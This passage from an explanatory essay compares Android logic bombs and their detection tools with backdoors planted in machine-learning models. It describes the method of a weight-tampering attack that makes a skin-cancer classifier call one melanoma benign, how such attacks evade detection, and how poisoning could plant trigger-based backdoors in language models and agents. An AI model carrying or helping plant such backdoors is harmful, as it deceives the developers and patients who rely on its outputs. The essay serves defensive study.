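Running a program in a test environment is a poor way to find a logic bomb, because the test may never meet the condition, as when a program tested in June is set to trigger in December. Looking for suspicious actions does not help much either, because the malicious behavior can use only actions the program is expected to take. A navigation app is supposed to read the user's location and send it over the internet, so the soldier's app does nothing unusual even when it returns the wrong route.

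Fratantonio and colleagues therefore designed their program, TriggerScope, to examine the check that guards an action more than the action itself. They reasoned that a logic bomb needs a condition that holds only in very specific circumstances.

TriggerScope works on the compiled app, where a check's meaning is no longer obvious. A comparison between today's date and 22 December 2016, for example, becomes an instruction that tests whether a stored number is zero. TriggerScope uses symbolic execution to trace how the program produced that number, with symbols such as "now" in place of actual values. This turns the test for zero back into "now is after 22 December 2016".

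The program then works out the full condition for reaching each block of code. Write p for "the date has passed" and q for "the user has asked for a route". The long route requires p AND q, and the short route requires (NOT p) AND q. Code that comes after both routes, such as the code that draws the map, runs under this condition:

(p AND q) OR ((NOT p) AND q) = q

This simplification removes the date, so TriggerScope does not wrongly report that drawing the map depends on the date. Without this step, everything after a date check would look suspicious.

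Finally, TriggerScope flags an app if a narrow check on the time, the location or a text message controls a sensitive operation, such as using the network or changing files. Fratantonio and colleagues tested it on 14 malicious apps and on 9,313 Google Play apps that they treated as harmless. Each step of the analysis reduced false alarms without causing TriggerScope to miss any of the malicious apps.

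| Apps flagged after each step | Harmless apps, of 9,313 | Malicious apps, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Any check on time, location or messages | 1,386 | 14 |
| Narrow checks only | 462 | 14 |
| Narrow checks that control a sensitive operation | 117 | 14 |
| After filtering out checks that are clearly benign | 35 | 14 |

The final false-alarm rate was 0.38%. Two of the 35 flagged apps had hidden functions that nobody had reported. One of them, RemoteLock, let owners lock and unlock a phone by sending it a keyword of their choice. Its code also contained a long fixed string, and the researchers confirmed on a real phone that a text message containing this string unlocked the device.

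The perfect score on malicious apps is weaker evidence than it looks. For a US defence research project, contractors had written 11 of the 14 apps to imitate state-sponsored malware, and the researchers chose apps whose conditions TriggerScope could handle. The Cerberus banking malware, which Samhi and Bartel mention, uses a different kind of condition. It reads the phone's motion sensor and stays inactive until the step count shows that a real person is carrying the phone.

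Samhi and Bartel tried to reproduce the false-alarm rate and could not. TriggerScope was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on 508,122 Android apps. It finished analysing 405,810 of them and flagged 99,651. About 70,000 of the flagged apps had no detections from any antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal, which gives a false-alarm rate of at least 17%.

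They could lower the rate to about 0.3%, for example by removing more than 90% of the entries from the list of sensitive operations. But their version would then have missed 70% to 95% of malicious apps. Even with the full list, it missed about 46%.

The two studies used different harmless apps, because the original list of apps no longer existed, and probably different lists of sensitive operations. Samhi and Bartel's list of operations had 12,755 entries, including one for displaying text on the screen. They do not claim to have fully explained the gap. Their version found the same bombs as TriggerScope in the three original malicious apps they could obtain.

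A more basic problem is that harmless programs use the same kinds of checks. An app may compare dates to see whether a free trial has ended, or keep trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out. Samhi and Bartel found one app that made a phone vibrate in a set pattern when it received a certain word, so that students could cheat in exams. Its check looks just like a logic bomb's, and only the action that follows shows that the app doesn't harm the phone's owner.

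Reading code is much more useful when a person follows up on what a program has flagged. Samhi and Bartel inspected 200 apps by hand, starting from the checks their program had reported, and needed less than two minutes on average to locate the malicious code. According to *TriggerScope*, an attacker can evade such a search by loading the harmful code while the app is running, or by moving the check to a web server that the defender cannot inspect. Later work such as *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection* focuses on locating the harmful part of an app instead of classifying the whole app as malicious or not.

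### A bomb for one picture

Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, brought the term "logic bomb" to machine learning in the same month that *BadNets* appeared. They studied ready-made components, such as networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. A developer can download such a network and add a small classifier that turns the features into a diagnosis, which takes far fewer resources than training everything from scratch.

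In the 2017 scenario, the attacker publishes a slightly altered copy of a popular component. A developer downloads it, perhaps as an update, adds a classifier and trains either the classifier or the whole system. The attacker does not know which classifier the developer will use, but has some of the same training data.

The "bomb" consists of one input, x∗, and the wrong answer the attacker wants for it, y∗. For example, x∗ could be a photograph of one patient's skin cancer and y∗ could be the label "benign". The attacker wants the altered component to produce this answer for x∗ and behave almost like the original on all other inputs.

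To find suitable changes, the attacker attaches a simple stand-in classifier to the component. For each weight θ, the attacker then computes how strongly a small change would favour the wrong answer:

effect of θ = ∂(score for y∗)/∂θ − sum of ∂(score for y)/∂θ over all other labels y

A weight is useful if it has a large effect in either direction. To avoid changing other patients' results, the attacker considers only weights that are close to zero compared with the rest of their layer, since these usually matter less for ordinary inputs. The attacker moves the most useful of them by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that helps the attack, then repeats the process with the remaining candidates.

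An invented example shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a network has 20 million weights and the attacker changes 6,800 of them by 0.001 each. If each change favors "benign" over "malignant" by 0.3 points per unit of weight, and the effects add up, the score for "benign" gains 6,800 × 0.001 × 0.3, or about 2 points, on the score for "malignant". A picture that started 1 point on the malignant side would end 1 point on the benign side, and its probability of being benign would rise from 27% to 73%.

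Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a copy of a well-known skin-cancer system, using 708 pictures of melanoma and 1,633 of harmless moles. The unaltered system was right 80.4% of the time. In each of 156 trials, they chose one melanoma picture that was not in the training data and altered the component so that the system would call it benign. They assumed that the attacker had half the developer's training data and that the developer retrained the whole system afterwards.

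With the best settings, the attack succeeded practically 100% of the time, and the system gave the wrong diagnosis an average probability of 76%. The success rate fell to 76% or 67% with a slightly looser or stricter rule for choosing weights, and to about 52% with the smallest changes tested.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many weights the attacker has to change. The figure is 3.3 in every thousand in the abstract but 0.34 in the table of results. The summary of the skin-cancer test gives 0.03%, or 0.3 in every thousand, which is close to the table's figure, so the table is probably correct.

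The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the effect on other patients. The introduction puts the difference at less than 2.5%, but in the detailed results 3.26% of the other pictures received a different diagnosis, which would be about 19 of the 585 or so test pictures. Some of these differences are probably unrelated to the attack, because training the same network twice also produces slightly different diagnoses, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

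They also attacked a system that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from hospital records. One component of the system represents each of 2,761 medical events, such as a test or a prescription, by 100 numbers. Changing the numbers for 20 events made the attack succeed more than 75% of the time and altered fewer than 1% of the other predictions. The attacker in this test needed about 22% of the training data.

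To estimate how many developers such an attack could reach, Zhang and colleagues examined 27,123 machine-learning projects that had been active on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2016. Of these, 3,738 (13.8%) used at least one of seven popular ready-made components. The figure is old, covers only those seven components, and doesn't measure how many projects had downloaded a malicious one.

### How the 2017 attack differs from a backdoor

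The trigger in the skin-cancer attack is one complete picture, not an added feature such as a yellow square or a pair of glasses. The formal definition of a backdoor from the first section barely applies, because there is no function t that an attacker could use to add the trigger to another patient's photograph. The attack is more like the one in *Poison Frogs!*, which also changed the answer for one chosen picture, but Shafahi and colleagues used poisoned training data, while Zhang and colleagues changed the weights directly.

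A logic bomb triggered by a single picture is hard to find because a tester would need that exact picture. The attacker also needs the picture before publishing the component. Zhang and colleagues tested each altered component on the same picture they had made it for. A clinic would normally take its own photograph, with different lighting and from a different angle, and their experiment does not show whether that photograph would still trigger the bomb.

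Zhang and colleagues suggest that reputable suppliers sign their components so that developers can detect an altered copy. However, the same model can exist in versions that round its numbers differently, and the attacker's changes are small enough to look like rounding. The supplier would therefore have to publish and sign a separate version for each format. Adding random noise to the weights is a less promising defence. In the hospital-records test, enough noise to weaken the attack lowered accuracy by as much as 17% for one disease.

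### Where the comparison holds

The same three parts describe bombs in software and in models:

| Attack | Carrier | Condition | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu's kill switch | His employer's network | His account is disabled | Lock out all users |
| "Holy Colbert" | An Android app | The date is 21 May 2011 | Send spam to all contacts |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reusable network | The input is one particular picture | Call a cancer benign |
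| Patch backdoor | A road-sign classifier | A sticker is on the sign | Read "stop" as "speed limit" |
| Composite backdoor | A face-recognition model | Two particular people appear together | Give a third person's name |

All of them stay inactive in ordinary use, so ordinary tests miss them. Before 9 September 2019, no routine check of the company's network would have set off the lockout, because Lu's account was still enabled.

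The payloads differ more than the table suggests. Lu's code could have done anything its access allowed. A classifier can only output one of its labels, so the harm depends on how the surrounding system uses that label. Misidentifying a person matters if the system then unlocks a door, but hardly matters if it only sorts holiday photographs. Coding agents are much closer to ordinary software because they can run commands.

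### Exact and learned conditions

A programmer writes the condition of a logic bomb, while a backdoored model learns its condition from examples. The Holy Colbert app compares two strings of digits, which either match or don't, so a date close to the trigger date, such as 20 May 2011, does not partly trigger it. A backdoor has no such sharp limit, because a trigger in a picture can be partly visible.

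This makes a backdoor less reliable. Lu's check would have given the same result every time, while patches and composite triggers fail on some inputs. A backdoor can also react to inputs the attacker never chose, like the unfamiliar strings in Iwahana and colleagues' tests.

A software logic bomb can also go off by accident. If an administrator had disabled Lu's account by mistake, the code would have caused the same lockout. Someone who had read the code could have predicted this, because the mistake would have met the condition exactly as Lu wrote it. When a model has learned the condition, even the attacker has to run tests to find out which inputs similar to the trigger also activate the backdoor.

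Models can also develop harmful shortcuts that nobody planted, as the natural trojans in TrojAI show. The closest software equivalent is a date bug, such as the year 2000 problem. Programs that stored only two digits of the year risked failing on a certain day. People call this a bug because nobody meant any harm, and programmers can see how it happened by reading the code, which they can't do with a model's weights.

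### What a defender can read, force or delete

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that a logic bomb's check is at a particular place in the program. A person who finds it can read the condition, see what it controls and delete it without affecting the rest. Lu put his initials in the name of his check. A model's weights contain no such line of code, so the defender has to retrain or edit the model and may damage its ordinary abilities.

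Software defenders can also make a program take a branch without meeting its condition. Samhi and Bartel describe tools that change a running app so that it executes code it would otherwise skip. The defender can then watch the payload without knowing which date or message would trigger it, although these tools sometimes force paths that could never occur when the app runs normally. ABS does something similar by raising the activity of one neuron, but the composite model had no single neuron that acted as such a branch.

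Some logic bombs, however, are hard to read. Samhi and Bartel mention a method for protecting apps from illegal copying in which the program doesn't store the value that satisfies a check. It stores only a hash, which is the result of applying a one-way function to that value. The program uses the correct value to decrypt the hidden code. Someone reading the program can see the check, but not what would satisfy it or what would happen next. The signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the same principle.

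Some backdoors are easier to locate than others. Microsoft's Lazarus project needed to edit fewer than ten neurons, and restoring those would be almost like deleting a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues' attack also changes individual weights, but it changes thousands of them by tiny amounts. A developer who had the original file could find every change if the altered copy had not been trained further, but would have no reason to use that copy.

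Software and models also look fairly similar in their false-alarm rates. Samhi and Bartel's program wrongly flagged at least 17% of apps, and EX-RAY flagged 20% of clean models when it searched for composite backdoors. Two minutes of reading may be enough to settle an alarm about an app, while a false alarm about a model can remain unresolved.

### Planting and setting off the attack

To plant a logic bomb, someone has to get code into a program. Lu could do it because he was a developer with access to the network, and the makers of malicious apps write the whole program themselves. Outsiders can sometimes contribute code through a shared library, but a careful developer can review that code before using it.

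An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model by supplying only training data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This is possible because a model learns its behaviour from the web pages used in training, whereas an ordinary program can read web pages without them becoming part of its instructions. The company that trains the model then builds the backdoor into its own product, and it may have no employee like Lu to investigate. The logic-bomb comparison works better for a dishonest training service or model supplier, who controls the product directly, as Lu did.

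Logic bombs and backdoors also differ in what the attacker has to do after planting them. A program can check the time, the phone's location or the state of a user account, so Lu's kill switch and the time bombs needed nothing more from the attacker. A classifier has only its input, and the attacker usually has to put the trigger there, for instance by wearing the right sunglasses in front of the camera. Most backdoors are therefore more like RCSAndroid, whose operator sends a message, than like Lu's kill switch.

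There are exceptions when the input describes the outside world. A language model can react to the year if its prompt contains the date, and an agent can react to a company's name in a file path. Rain can set off the umbrella backdoor of Lin and colleagues because people open umbrellas. These backdoors behave most like classic logic bombs, since they can go off without the attacker's involvement and perhaps without their knowledge.

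### Which name fits a composite trigger?

Security specialists use "trojan", "logic bomb" and "backdoor" for different aspects of an attack, and one program can be all three. "Trojan" describes the carrier, which is software that people install because it looks useful but that also does harm. Samhi and Bartel found logic bombs inside trojans, but a trojan can also do harm immediately, without any condition.

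The term "Trojan" fits a composite backdoor if a dishonest supplier delivers a face-recognition model that works well but hides an extra rule. However, the term doesn't describe the attack's distinctive feature, the combination of two familiar classes.

"Logic bomb" describes the condition better than "backdoor" does, because the combination is a logical AND. It also suits the umbrella attack, which can be triggered without the attacker and may do harm at random. But the term suggests an exact rule at a definite place in the code, and a defender who took it literally would look for a rule that does not exist. "Bomb" also suggests a single destructive event, whereas a composite backdoor can give the same false answer repeatedly without damaging the model.

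A backdoor in ordinary software is a hidden way around normal access controls, such as the secret string in RemoteLock. Lin and colleagues' door example is very close to this, since the two people can enter as someone else whenever they like, so "backdoor" is the best name for the composite attack in general. For the umbrella version, "logic bomb" is a useful comparison as long as it refers to how the attack starts, not how a defender could find it.

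Software attackers may be moving towards the same idea. *Beyond Conventional Triggers* (2026) presents logic bombs whose conditions match an app's normal use of a phone's sensors, so the conditions do not seem rare or strange. TriggerScope's search for narrow checks would be less useful against these bombs.
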